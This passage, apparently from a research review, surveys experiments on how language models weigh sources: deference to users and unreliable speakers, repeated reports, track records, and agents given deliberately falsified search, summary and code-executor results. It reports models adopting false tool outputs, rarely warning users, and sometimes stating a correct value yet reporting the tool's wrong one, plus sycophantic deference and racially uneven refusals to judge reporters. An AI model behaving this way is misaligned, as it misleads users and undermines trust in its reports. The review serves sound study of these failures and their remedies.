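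The same models also followed sources whose accuracy was not stated. When the prompt said that the user's dog thought an option was right, the odds of that option rose about 11-fold in Qwen and 8-fold in Gemma. Under Bayes' rule, these increases would be justified if the dog were right 79% and 73% of the time, respectively. A friend's opinion had nearly the same effect as the dog's, and a professor's had a somewhat larger one. Even the opinion of a malicious actor trying to mislead the model raised the odds by about half, which would be justified for a source that was right 34% of the time.

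When a professor in the prompt said that an option was not the answer, the option's odds fell by a factor of about 22 in Qwen and 4.5 in Gemma. But the models did not treat a speaker's very low accuracy figure as evidence against the option that the speaker chose.

Training may explain part of this. The researchers trained a small artificial model with two sources, one informative and one useless, and rewarded it equally for following either. It learned to follow the useless source, though less than the informative one. They present this as a possible cause and do not claim that Qwen and Gemma acquired the behavior this way.

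Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, report a more favourable result for four much larger models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, called Luna and Terra. The prompt endorsed a wrong answer and said what percentage of previous questions the source had answered correctly. All four models followed the source more often as this percentage rose. The two experiments differ in several ways:

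| | *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* | Shapira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two models with about 2 billion effective parameters | Four frontier models |
| Option the source names | Right or wrong | Always wrong |
| Questions | Chosen to cover the full range of starting probabilities | Only those the model first answered correctly |
| Measurement | Change in the option's odds over repeated answers | Share of answers that switch to the named option |

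The results do not contradict each other. In both experiments, a higher stated accuracy increased the source's influence, as Bayes' rule requires. The small-model test also measured the size of the effect and found it wrong at both ends of the scale. The frontier-model test counted changed answers, and that count does not show whether influence rose by the right amount.

A model that switches to a wrong answer can be applying Bayes' rule correctly. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives 95% probability to the right answer and 1% to the wrong answer that the source names. If the source is 90% accurate, the ratio is $9 \times 0.9/0.1 = 81$, and the model should keep its answer because 81 × 1% is less than 95%. If the source is 95% accurate, the ratio is 171 and the model should switch. Judging whether a model switches at the right point therefore requires knowing its starting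 probabilities.

Shapira and colleagues also found that models more willing to follow a poor source were more willing to follow a good one. In a test where the suggested answer was right half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and a credible source's suggestion in 27%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus was harder to mislead but also harder to correct. Prompts that told models not to defer to the user reduced both harmful and helpful changes of answer, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models.

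In two small open models, deference to users and responsiveness to other sources depended partly on the same weights. When the researchers set to zero 1,000 weights that supported deference to users, the models also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results, including when those sources were right. General performance stayed nearly the same. A designer who makes a model more sceptical should therefore check that it still accepts good corrections.

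### Repeated and copied reports

A source that repeats itself adds no new evidence. A second source adds evidence only to the extent that it did not copy the first, which is why copying distorted the estimates in the three-source equations. *Whose Facts Win?* tests repetition by presenting models with a government table and a conflicting value from social media users, the source type the models had preferred least. The researchers presented the social media value in three ways and measured the average change in preference compared with a single user's table.

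| How the social media value appeared | Average change | Source preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 34 points | Social media |
| One table naming both users | 6 points | Government |
| The same user's table twice | 30 points | Social media |

The first two versions contain the same information, so they should have had the same effect. The third names only one user, so it should have had no more effect than a single table. Instead, the models responded mainly to how many times the text appeared. Someone could mislead such a model by posting the same claim several times, even without a source that the model rates highly.

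Telling the models to consider the credibility of the sources and not to be influenced by simple repetition reduced the effect of repetition, but in most cases the models did not return to their original preferences. Additional training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect in the contest between government and social media from 33 to 7 points. The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement carried over to new types of source.

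Training a model to ignore repetition risks making it ignore independent confirmation too. Two users who separately checked the same fact would provide more evidence than one, and they might well write nearly identical reports. To distinguish such reports from mere repetition, the model needs information about where each one came from.

Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts that distinguished an original observation from the messengers who passed it on, and said which observation each message came from. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a message changed the choice of answer by 2 percentage points, and adding a second messenger with the same original observation changed it by 6. When the second messenger carried a separate observation, the choice changed by a further 59 points. This pattern is broadly right, although the same model ignored the sources' past records.

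Separate observations also had a large effect on GPT-5.4 (75 points) and GPT-6 Sol (42 points). But in another part of the benchmark, which varied independence together with past records and the quality of the evidence, the effect was less than 1 point for GPT-6 Sol and still 70 points for GPT-5.4. So a model that discounts copies in one arrangement of the evidence may not do so in another.

The contrast with *Whose Facts Win?* suggests that models handle copies better when the prompt states the origin of each report. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to stating the origin. When Zhang and colleagues presented the same facts as a list organised by source and origin instead of in prose, the effect of a separate observation increased by 9 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 11 points in Qwen3.6-27B, which gives this explanation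 some support.

Search results rarely come with such a list. If five news sites reprint a regional bulletin without credit, the model receives five reports and has to infer their common origin from wording, dates or links. A retrieval program could delete exact duplicates before the model reads them, which would have solved the problem in *Whose Facts Win?*. But it would miss rewritten copies, and it could delete one of two matching reports from people who had each checked the river themselves.

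## Experiments on language models shown a track record

A source's past reports are usually better evidence of its reliability than its name or job title. To use them, a model has to determine which reports were right, how much evidence they provide, and whether they bear on the current question, and then act on the result.

### Naming the most reliable peer

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) showed models five earlier questions and the answers four other models, called peers, had given to each. The history did not mark any answer as right or wrong, so a model had to judge the answers by its own knowledge to find the reliable peer, as in belief-based updating.

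A first experiment showed that training a model to give correct final answers does not teach it to use a source's track record. The researchers trained small models alongside one peer that was always right and one that was always wrong, then swapped the peers' roles for the final question. A model that trusted the record should have done much worse after the swap, but when the peers also gave their reasoning, accuracy fell by at most 5.4 percentage points. The models had learned little from the peers' earlier answers and were mostly judging each new answer directly.

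The proposed method separates the two tasks:

1. The model reads only the history and names the most trustworthy peer.
2. It then reads that name, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history, and gives its own answer.
3. During training, it earns one reward for naming the right peer and another for a correct final answer.

Zhou and colleagues trained two small Qwen models this way and gave larger models the same two steps without training. In the harder test, one peer was always right and the other three gave deliberately wrong answers. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The table shows results when peers gave answers without reasoning. A random guess would identify the reliable peer 25% of the time.

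| Model | Named the reliable peer, MMLU-Pro | Named the reliable peer, GPQA | GPQA accuracy without history | GPQA accuracy with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B (trained) | 96.7% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3-8B (trained) | 86.7% | 40.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 85.0% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 92.5% | 87.5% | 97.5% |

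The small models probably did worse on GPQA partly because they knew fewer of the answers, but that does not seem to be the whole explanation. Suppose a model answers 55% of four-option questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly. If it answered the five old questions itself and picked the peer it agreed with most often, its pick would be right about 75% of the time.

Final answers usually improved too. Zhou and colleagues compared the method with models that saw the peers' new answers but no history. With deceptive peers, accuracy rose in 31 of 32 comparisons. With ordinary peers of differing ability, it rose in 23, stayed the same in four and fell in five. Many of these differences are uncertain, because the GPQA test had only 40 questions, each worth 2.5 points.

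A model that named the right peer did not always follow it. GPT-5-mini answered only 86% of the GPQA questions correctly when it had named the peer that was always right, though copying that peer would have scored 100%. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 66.7% when the peer with the perfect record got the new MMLU-Pro question wrong and another peer got it right. A source that builds trust in order to deceive could exploit a model that follows a peer this closely.

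### How much evidence stands behind an estimate

Reducing five rounds to a name discards information about how much evidence there was. Suppose one source has been right in one of two reports and another in 20 of 40. With a uniform prior, both have an estimated reliability of 50%. One more correct report should raise the first estimate to 60% but the second only to 51%.

In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues tested whether language models make this distinction, using coin tosses. They gave models up to 64 tosses, either written out one by one or summarised as counts of heads and tails. They then added new tosses, usually 16, and measured how much the old and new evidence affected the model's estimate. If the estimate changes by $a$ for each unit change in the old share of heads, and by $S$ for each unit change in the share among $m$ new tosses, the old evidence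 is worth

$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

new tosses. For 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a Bayesian reasoner with a uniform prior has $a = 64/82$ and $S = 16/82$, so $w = 64$.

Nine open models gave 64 coin tosses the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses when the tosses were written out, and of between 9 and 151 when they were summarised. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion. The largest model's weighting also changed with the wording of the question. It gave a summary of 64 tosses the weight of 9 when asked how many of the next hundred tosses would be heads, and of 25 when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

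Errors of this size would matter for judging a source. Suppose a source was right in 48 of its first 64 reports but only 4 of the next 16, or 65% overall. A model that counted the first 64 reports as 20 would estimate 53%, and one that counted them as 151 would estimate 70%. The first model gives too much weight to a bad run, and the second model's estimate falls too slowly when a source has become worse.

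Written reasoning largely removed the problem. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. The models followed the written total even when they had miscounted, so it is safer for an ordinary program to keep the counts.

Li and colleagues also had a source state the coin's probability of heads, and told the models that the source had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time. A Bayesian reasoner would discount the statement at first and drop it once the tosses contradicted it. Only one of the six models tested, Qwen3-32B, did both.

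### Whether a record carries over to another subject

Even an exact count of correct forecasts may be irrelevant to the next question, because a good river forecaster may know nothing about disease. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models a twenty-week log of river forecasts by two people in an invented village, alongside the actual outcomes. One forecaster was right in 18 of the 20 weeks and the other in 10.

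With a uniform prior, those records imply reliabilities of 86% and 50%. If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, a new forecast should be 36 points more credible from the better forecaster. Each model's ratings for the two forecasters differed by between 15.5 points (Llama 3.3 70B) and 41.1 points (Qwen3.5-27B), so all six models used the record.

The forecasters then endorsed explanations of village events. For example, they attributed a recurring fever either to conditions in the goat pens or to spirits of the burial ground. Five models rated natural explanations 18 to 30 points more credible when the forecaster had the better record, but spiritual ones at most 6 points more credible. The record hardly affected Llama's ratings of either kind.

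The models rated the spiritual explanations as very unlikely before anyone endorsed them, which may have limited the record's effect. Guan therefore asked the models to answer as residents of a village that takes spirits to exist, which raised the initial ratings to between 26 and 63 out of 100. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the record still added only 5 to 9 points to spiritual explanations, compared with about 25 to natural ones. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek-V3 and disappeared for Qwen, so low initial ratings probably explain Qwen's first result. This version used only one response per prompt.

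The explanations have no true answers, so the experiment can't show how much a track record should carry over to them. But the effect on natural explanations looks too large in some models. In GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, skill at forecasting the river counted as much on questions such as the cause of a fever as on the next river forecast.

A source's explanation of its method also mattered. When the better forecaster claimed to hear from a river spirit instead of reading a marked post, the track record's effect on natural explanations fell by 5 to 18 points, even though the log was identical. This drop can be reasonable, because someone who misunderstands why their forecasts succeed may be a poor guide to other causes.

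### A reporter with no record

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) studied how models judge a new source, which has no record in any subject. The experiment used two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. A model had to judge which urn a chip came from, using a chip it saw and another person's report of a second chip. The reporter told the truth 80% of the time, but the prompt did not give this rate, and the model had to state its own estimate of it.

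Let $p$ be the share of red chips in the red urn and of blue chips in the blue one, and let $q$ be the reporter's reliability. A report of a red chip has a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}{(1-p)q + p(1-q)} .$$

If $p$ is 0.7 and both urns are equally likely beforehand, seeing a red chip raises the probability of the red urn to 70%. A report of a red chip from someone who is right 80% of the time raises it only to 62%. If the model sets $q$ at 0.5, the report has no effect.

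Models from OpenAI and Anthropic often answered 0.5 and explained that they were declining to judge the person. How often they declined depended on how the reporter was described. The prompt did not contain enough information to determine the right figure, but the evidence was the same for every reporter. In the model set-up with the widest gap, the model declined for 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When models did give an estimate, they rated Black reporters as slightly more trustworthy, so an audit of those estimates alone would miss the gap in how often they declined. Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the rate at which they declined.

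Telling the models whether reports had been true reduced the racial gap in trust more than warnings did. In a version with twelve rounds, the models received this feedback after each round, and the researchers scored the models' stated trust. By the last rounds, trust in Black and white reporters with identical records differed by less than 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, in four of five model set-ups.

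### When a check is worth its price

A reliability estimate is useful only if it leads to better decisions. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested this with 324 invented scenarios covering 23 kinds of joint work, such as reviewing plans and responding to alarms. In each scenario, a model makes three decisions, such as whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or use a backup. Because the prompt states the rules, probabilities and costs, the researchers can work backwards from the last decision to find the action with the lowest expected total cost.

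In one scenario, a partner does a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another of type X. At each type of job, the partner is either strong, with a 90% chance of success, or weak, with a 30% chance. The initial probability that it is strong is 70%. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X to strong or weak with equal odds. On the last job, failure costs 12, and a backup that never fails costs 3.5. If the first job succeeds, the calculation is:

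1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the partner is strong at X rises from 0.70 to 0.875.
2. The software change lowers it to $0.6 \times 0.875 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.725$.
3. The chance of success on the last job is $0.725 \times 0.9 + 0.275 \times 0.3 = 0.735$.
4. Relying on the partner has an expected cost of $12 \times 0.265 = 3.18$, which is less than 3.5, so the model should rely on it.

If the first job fails, the same steps give a 51% chance of success and an expected cost of 5.88, so the model should use the backup. The result of job Y makes no difference.

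A check is worth buying only if its result might change what the model does next. Suppose that, after the successful first job, the model could pay to learn for certain whether the partner is still strong at X. It would rely on a strong partner, at an expected cost of 1.2, and replace a weak one with the backup, at a cost of 3.5. This would lower the average cost from 3.18 to 1.83, so the check would be worth up to 1.35. If the backup cost 9, however, the check would be worth nothing, because the model should rely even on a weak partner, at an expected cost of 8.4.

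In another scenario, an archive team can test a junior source for 0.30. The result would save an average of only 0.046 in later costs, so testing raises the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Six of the seven models bought the test.

The table includes two other comparisons. One uses 36 pairs of prompts that differ in the evidence or the rule behind it. This difference changes the best choice in some pairs but not in others. The other comparison uses 32 scenarios in which the best choice is not to buy an optional test.

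| Model | All three decisions optimal | Changed or kept its choice correctly (of 36 pairs) | Both choices optimal (of 36 pairs) | Needless tests bought (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 36 | 35 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 36 | 34 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 33 | 29 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 36 | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 35 | 30 | 21 |
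| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 32 | 29 | 14 |

Gemini and Sonnet responded to the evidence in every pair but bought the most needless tests. They also tended to choose too much protection. In one scenario, the best choice was a default contract after the partner succeeded and a performance contract after it failed. Both models chose the performance contract after success and a guaranteed contract after failure, so they adjusted in the right direction but were too cautious in both cases.

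Of the 108 needless tests that the models bought, 107 examined the partner that would stay on the job, which is sensible because the result remains relevant. But 61 of the 108 could not have reduced later costs at all. The models seem to have tested because they were uncertain, without comparing the fee with the value of a better decision. This is an interpretation, because the benchmark scores only the choices. Some models also skipped useful tests, including Haiku, which did so in 8 of the 42 scenarios where testing was worthwhile.

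Some models also overlooked information they could have gained from ordinary work. In one scenario, reserving routes from two advisers had an expected immediate cost of 1.837, compared with 1.860 for using one adviser's route. Using one route would show whether that adviser was right, while reserving both would show only whether at least one was. Because of this extra information, using one route had a lower expected total cost, 8.681 rather than 9.282. In 15 scenarios of this kind, Sol always chose the more informative action, Sonnet did so once and Haiku never did. However, Sonnet chose an explicit audit in all seven matched scenarios where an audit was the best choice.

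To see whether poor reliability estimates caused the mistakes, Chu and Huang added the exact probabilities of the partner's hidden states to the prompts in 24 scenarios. Among valid decisions with the same history, this corrected 18 and made 10 worse across all seven models. Haiku fixed six errors and made five new ones. Qwen's number of fully optimal scenarios rose from 12 to 20, but much of the gain came from giving usable answers more often. Accurate probabilities alone did not reliably produce good decisions, although the test had limited room to show an improvement because most decisions were already right.

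### Confidence and clarifying questions

The partner-reliance benchmark supplies the costs but doesn't ask models how confident they are. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) measured both confidence and actions in a block-building game. Two speakers, Pia and Lisa, each gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out a colour or a number. The natural guess was to repeat the colour or number used just before. This guess was always right for Pia but wrong for Lisa in 8 of the 12 cases. The model saw the intended structure after every attempt.

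In one version, models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In the other, they gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. If a guess is right with probability $p$, guessing earns $20p - 10$ points on average, while asking and then building correctly earns 5. Asking is therefore the better choice only when $p$ is below 75%. A model that had learned how Pia and Lisa differ would ask Pia nothing and ask Lisa about every unclear instruction.

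| Model | Drop in confidence on unclear instructions with Lisa | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.10 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 showed the clearest change in confidence but almost never asked a question. Gemini asked about nearly every unclear instruction, whoever gave it, and so spent almost 60 points on unnecessary questions to Pia. All three models kept high confidence in Lisa's complete instructions, so they did not simply distrust everything she said.

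Human participants did distinguish between the speakers. The 40 people who asked at least one question asked in 37% of trials with Lisa and 28% with Pia, although they received no replies and gained nothing by asking. The models had a reward for asking the right speaker.

### Stated rules, short histories and lasting memory

Chu and Huang state in their prompts how often a strong partner succeeds and how likely its ability is to change. A deployed system would have to estimate both. GPT-5.6 Sol's result therefore shows that a model can apply such figures well, but not that it can estimate them. Each model also attempted each scenario only once, so the benchmark does not show how consistent each model's choices are.

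The histories are short, and the sources often differ widely in reliability. In the deceptive-peer test, one peer was always right and the others were never right. Suppose instead that two peers are right 90% and 70% of the time, and a model sees five correctly graded answers from each. If it chooses the peer with more right answers and guesses when they tie, it will find the better peer only 78% of the time. The model should remain unsure in that case, but it can't express doubt if the method only lets it name the most trustworthy peer.

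Feedback is also unusually quick and dependable in most of these experiments. The block-building game shows the intended structure after every attempt, and the river log lists every outcome. Some of Chu and Huang's scenarios delay feedback or hide it when the model uses a backup, but the model still has the rules that govern the feedback. In ordinary use, evidence that a document was wrong may reach a model only weeks later, and the model may then have to work out which of several sources caused the error.

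None of these experiments tests whether a model keeps a reliability estimate from one task to the next. The prompt contains the history, and the model carries nothing over from earlier tests. A system that works with the same sources for months would need to store their records and eventually summarise them. The coin experiments suggest that a summary can change how much old evidence influences the model, even when the counts are correct. A separate program could store the counts and update the estimates, but the model would still have to use them when it answers.

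## Experiments on agents whose tools return wrong results

In the track-record experiments, researchers put the reports in the prompt. A language-model *agent* gathers its own evidence by choosing which tools to call and reading the results, and it can call the tools again before answering. If a tool is faulty, the agent usually has no record of the tool's past errors and has to detect the fault from the results.

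### Changing only the answer

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a second language model that summarises documents, and a code executor, which runs programs that the agent writes. They altered only the parts of each result that affected the answer. One search question asked which animal first orbited the Earth. The test worked like this:

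1. The model answers three times without a tool. All 14 models correctly named Laika.
2. The model gets the search tool and writes a query. The search service returns up to five results, each with a title, a web address and an extract.
3. Before the model sees the results, another model rewrites the relevant passages to name Albert II, a monkey that reached space earlier but never orbited. It leaves unrelated passages alone.
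4. If the model searches again, the new results get the same treatment.
5. The model gives its final answer. Several models answered Albert II.

The *adoption rate* is the share of cases with false tool output in which the false content reaches the final answer. The *override rate* is the same share, counting only questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

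For the summarising model, the researchers replaced one main claim in each summary. One false claim was that the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, uses convolution instead of attention. For the code executor, they multiplied every number in the output by a factor fixed for each problem. The logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5 is 7.047, so with a factor of 1.2 the executor would return 8.456.

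| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summarising model | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These averages are for plausible errors. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the models adopted it only 12.6% of the time. The models therefore checked whether an answer made sense, though not reliably. In half of the arithmetic problems, the altered result also had the wrong sign. Models adopted 14.7% of those results and 56.3% of the ones with the right sign.

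A model that resists one faulty tool may still follow another. Muse Glimmer and GPT-5.4-nano each solved about 93% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but wrong results from the executor overrode 4.7% of Muse Glimmer's correct answers and 60.2% of GPT-5.4-nano's. With the search tool, Muse Glimmer's override rate was 59.1%.

Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller search test on four frontier models. Override rates were 33.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, 34.9% for Grok 4.6, 36.5% for GPT-5.4 and 40.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test had only 90 questions, and each model tried each question once with the tool and once without. Sonnet's 95% range runs from 14% to 55%, so the results are too imprecise to rank the models, but they show that frontier models have the problem too.

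The search test is also harsher than an encounter with one bad web page, because all the passages that bear on the answer agree and a second search returns more of them. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining several facts, and scored it out of 100 on how closely the words of its answers matched the correct ones. The agent scored 39.1 when only the first search was misleading, 44.8 when every search was accurate, and 4.7 when every search returned the wrong passages.

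### Noticing an error and passing it on

Nearly every model made more tool calls with a faulty executor than with a working one, which suggests that something in the results prompted further checks. But only 4.2% of answers that contained false search or code results included a warning to the user, or 1.5% when Muse Glimmer is excluded.

The models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues examined runs in which the model ended up giving the executor's false number. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs, and stated the correct value in 73% and 64%. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano mentioned a conflict in only 4% and 14%, but the comparison is not fair because OpenAI supplies summaries of their reasoning instead of the full text.

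These percentages leave out runs in which the model rejected the false number, so they don't show how often noticing a conflict leads to a correct answer. The count of conflicts also includes remarks about rounding and formatting. The figures for the correct value are less open to other explanations.

Simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of three models could also separate correct executor results almost perfectly from false ones that the model went on to accept. In the workplace-chat experiment, similar classifiers did little better than chance once several sources were present. The arithmetic task is much simpler, and its classifiers may have detected that a number looked odd even if the model had no usable judgement that it was wrong.

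A model can express doubt without changing its answer. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail when it used more hedging words after its first search.

The prompt may have contributed to models adopting false numbers. It instructed models with an executor to use the tool to solve the problem, and some may have taken this to mean they should report whatever the tool returned. When the user's message supplied the same false numbers, six models adopted only 1.8% of them, compared with 40.2% from the executor. For search results, whether the information came from the user or the tool made little difference.

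### When trusting the tool is a mistake

One can object that an agent should follow a tool that is usually right, and that some errors are the price of this policy. Let $e$ be the tool's error rate on questions of a given kind, and $m$ the probability that the model's own answer is right. Suppose the two disagree, one of them is right, and their errors are independent. The odds in favour of the tool are then

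$$\frac{(1-e)(1-m)}{e\,m},$$

which is greater than 1 whenever the tool is right more often than the model. If the tool errs 2% of the time and the model is 90% sure of its own answer, the tool is right in 84% of such disagreements. An ideal agent that was 90% sure of every answer would follow the tool every time, and its override rate with altered results would be 100%. A high override rate therefore shows how much damage a faulty tool can do, but it doesn't prove that the agent reasoned badly.

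If the model is 99.5% sure, the tool is right in only 20% of disagreements, so following it is a mistake. The Laika question is probably one of these cases, because the answer is well known and can't change. Across all questions with unchanging answers, the override rate was still 54%. A model has better reason to defer to the tool about who is chancellor, since its training data may be out of date.

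The 2% figure also stops applying once the agent has evidence of a fault. Since 2.5 to the power of 8 is about 1,526, the logarithm of 637.1 is below 8, so the executor's answer of 8.456 must be wrong. The agent could also run 2 + 2 through the executor, which would return 4.8 and reveal both the fault and the factor. This is online estimation with a known answer, and it takes one extra call. An agent that states the correct value, sees that the tool's value differs and still reports the tool's value can't justify this by the tool's usual reliability.

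The override rate can also overstate what a model knows. Yang and colleagues gave agents a four-option question and a false report on a long text, and found an override rate of 91.9%. Without the report, the models averaged 40.3% correct, compared with 25% for random guessing. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, more than a third of the answers that counted as known were lucky guesses. Deferring to a report from a model that had read the text was reasonable in this experiment.

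Zhang and colleagues also tested agents whose searches returned no information, so their results can be used to calculate how often a tool can mislead an agent before it does more harm than good. If an agent scores $C$ with a correct tool, $N$ with no information and $M$ with a misleading tool, the threshold is a share $(C-N)/(C-M)$ of questions.

| Agent and task | Correct tool | No information | Misleading tool | Break-even error rate |
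|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, multi-step questions | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multi-step questions | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, checking claims | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, multi-step questions | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |

Real search tools probably return misleading results far less often than this, so these agents are better off with search than without it. The margin is smaller for GPT-4o, which answers more questions correctly without search. But the calculation only compares always using a tool with never using it, and an agent that could identify the wrong results would do better than either.

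*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) gave agents a neural network that predicts a paper's subject partly from the papers linked to it by citations. Agents based on Qwen2.5-7B repeated the network's answer 97.6–99.2% of the time. The network was right in 30% of cases when few linked papers shared the paper's subject, and in 71% when most did. The agents' accuracy without tools was lower, at 16% and 42% respectively, so they were usually right to prefer the network to their own judgement. However, in 83% of cases they made only one call and never requested a separate score designed to flag likely errors.

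Wang and Vemuri then tested a rule for papers whose neighbours mostly had the same subject. It ignored the network and instead used an agent that looked up the neighbours' subjects. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83% where most neighbours shared the paper's own subject, but it dropped elsewhere, and overall accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%. More elaborate rules helped little, because the available signals did not reliably identify which predictions were wrong.

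A tool's record covers only what the tool checks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash ran a tool for verifying evidence and reported that all the timestamps were consistent, but the tool did not check whether the recorded locations were physically plausible.

### Remedies and their costs

Researchers have to test each remedy with working tools as well as faulty ones, as with the prompts against deferring to users. Yang and colleagues tried adding three instructions: to compare the result with the model's own knowledge, to run a different check if the two conflicted, and to disclose any conflict to the user. They also tried reliability labels, further training and *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activity as it writes. To steer the model, they measured the average difference in that activity between false and correct results, then added a multiple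 of the difference.

| Remedy | Adoption of false results | Accuracy when the tool is right |
|---|---|---|
| Search: compare with own knowledge | 75.4% → 67.6% | 94.2% → 90.9% |
| Search: run a different check | 75.4% → 70.0% | 94.2% → 94.2% |
| Search: label results "low" reliability | 75.4% → 70.3% | not measured |
| Search: preference training (Qwen3-30B) | 83.1% → 78.4% | 92.8% → 91.1% |
| Code: compare with own knowledge | 40.2% → 31.2% | 99.8% → 100.0% |
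| Code: run a different check | 40.2% → 30.4% | 99.8% → 99.9% |
| Code: mild steering (Qwen3-30B) | 58% → 45% | 100% → 100% |
| Code: strong steering (Qwen3-30B) | 58% → 3% | 100% → 10% |

The instruction to run a different check is the best of these for general use, although most of the problem remained. It may help more with search in practice, because the second search in this test usually returned the same false answer. In search, the comparison instruction lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct results from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models lost almost no accuracy. The instruction to disclose conflicts had the smallest effect on adoption with all three tools.

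Reliability labels had little influence even when the prompt told models to consider them. Models adopted 71.5% of false results labelled 0.10 and 73.7% of those labelled 0.95. The small models in the earlier experiments likewise responded weakly to stated accuracy. A label also helps only if the tool's provider knows how reliable the result is.

Preference training used pairs of responses to the same false tool result and taught the model to favour the one that did not adopt it. All three models tested then adopted false results less often, but only by about 1 to 5 percentage points. Training on examples of successful tool use raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate by 12 points and lowered its accuracy with correct results by 11 points. The training sets contained only a few hundred examples, so larger ones might work better.

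The steering results show why the adoption of false numbers is a poor target on its own. Under strong steering, Qwen3-30B adopted almost no false numbers, but it answered only 2% of those problems correctly and gave no usable answer in 38% of runs. Mild steering raised its accuracy with the faulty executor from 23% to 29%. The same mild setting lowered Gemma-4-31B's adoption by 3 points and its accuracy by 10.

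Rejecting a false result helps only if the agent has something better to use. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that accepted a search result only when repeated queries gave consistent answers. The filter helped Qwen2.5-7B somewhat but harmed Llama-3.1-8B, which could answer very few questions without search.

### Confidence after using a tool

An agent that can't correct a false result could at least state low confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how confident a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was in its wrong answers. It compared the model without tools, prompted to use a tool, and trained to use it. The figures below are average confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong, so lower is better.

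| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

The proposed explanation is that a faulty program often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns some text, which the agent treats as a sign that its answer is right. This is plausible but untested. The search questions were factual and the code questions mathematical, so the difference may come partly from the subject. Error messages also wouldn't expose the altered executor, which ran normally but returned a wrong number. Even with code, the model was about 87–89% confident in its wrong answers after training.

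*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents were also overconfident with each of three prompting methods. Their confidence scores were higher than their success rate, but the scores still helped to rank answers by how likely they were to be right.

Xuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward both correct answers and accurate confidence. If the agent states a confidence of $q$ between 0 and 1, its reward is

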